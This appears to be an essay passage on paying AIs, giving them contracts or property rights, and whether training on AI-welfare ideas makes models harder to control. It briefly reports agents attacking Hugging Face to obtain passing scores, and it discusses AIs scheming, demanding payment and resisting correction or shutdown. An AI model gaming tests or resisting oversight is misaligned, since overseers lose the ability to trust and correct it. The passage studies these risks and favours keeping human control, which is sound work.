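Contracts, deals and territory all treat an AI as a party with interests of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks it is very dangerous to protect the welfare of AI models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports his argument that models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters.

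Redwood Research acknowledges that offering to pay AIs could help create demands for payment, which gives this argument some support. If people set up a foundation to pay AIs, later models will learn about it in training. Some might then ask for a deal even though they had never been scheming and had nothing to offer. Others might come to believe that not paying AIs is unjust.

Salib and Goldstein answer that the rights they propose depend on whether an AI pursues goals and responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious or can suffer. People could therefore let an AI make contracts without telling it that it has feelings. This only partly answers Suleyman, because an AI that owned property would have something to defend, whatever it had been taught about its welfare.

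Another reply is that an AI can have goals that bring it into conflict with people even if nobody has told it that its interests matter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a passing score. If more powerful systems develop such goals, refusing to recognise those goals will not remove them, and may make it harder to offer a believable deal. Redwood Research expects human promises to be less credible if politically important groups dismiss AI welfare or rights.

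Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training two otherwise identical models, giving only one of them documents about AI welfare, rights and payments, and comparing how often each resisted correction or shutdown. They could also test documents about payments separately from documents about welfare, since a company might be able to offer payments without encouraging ideas about welfare.

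Until there is good evidence, it seems safer to begin with proposals that leave people's control intact, such as storing weights, negotiating honestly and paying small amounts for things people can check. Property rights would be harder to take back. Salib and Goldstein think people would unite to withdraw them if AIs did something terrible, but by then the AIs might own businesses that many people depended on.
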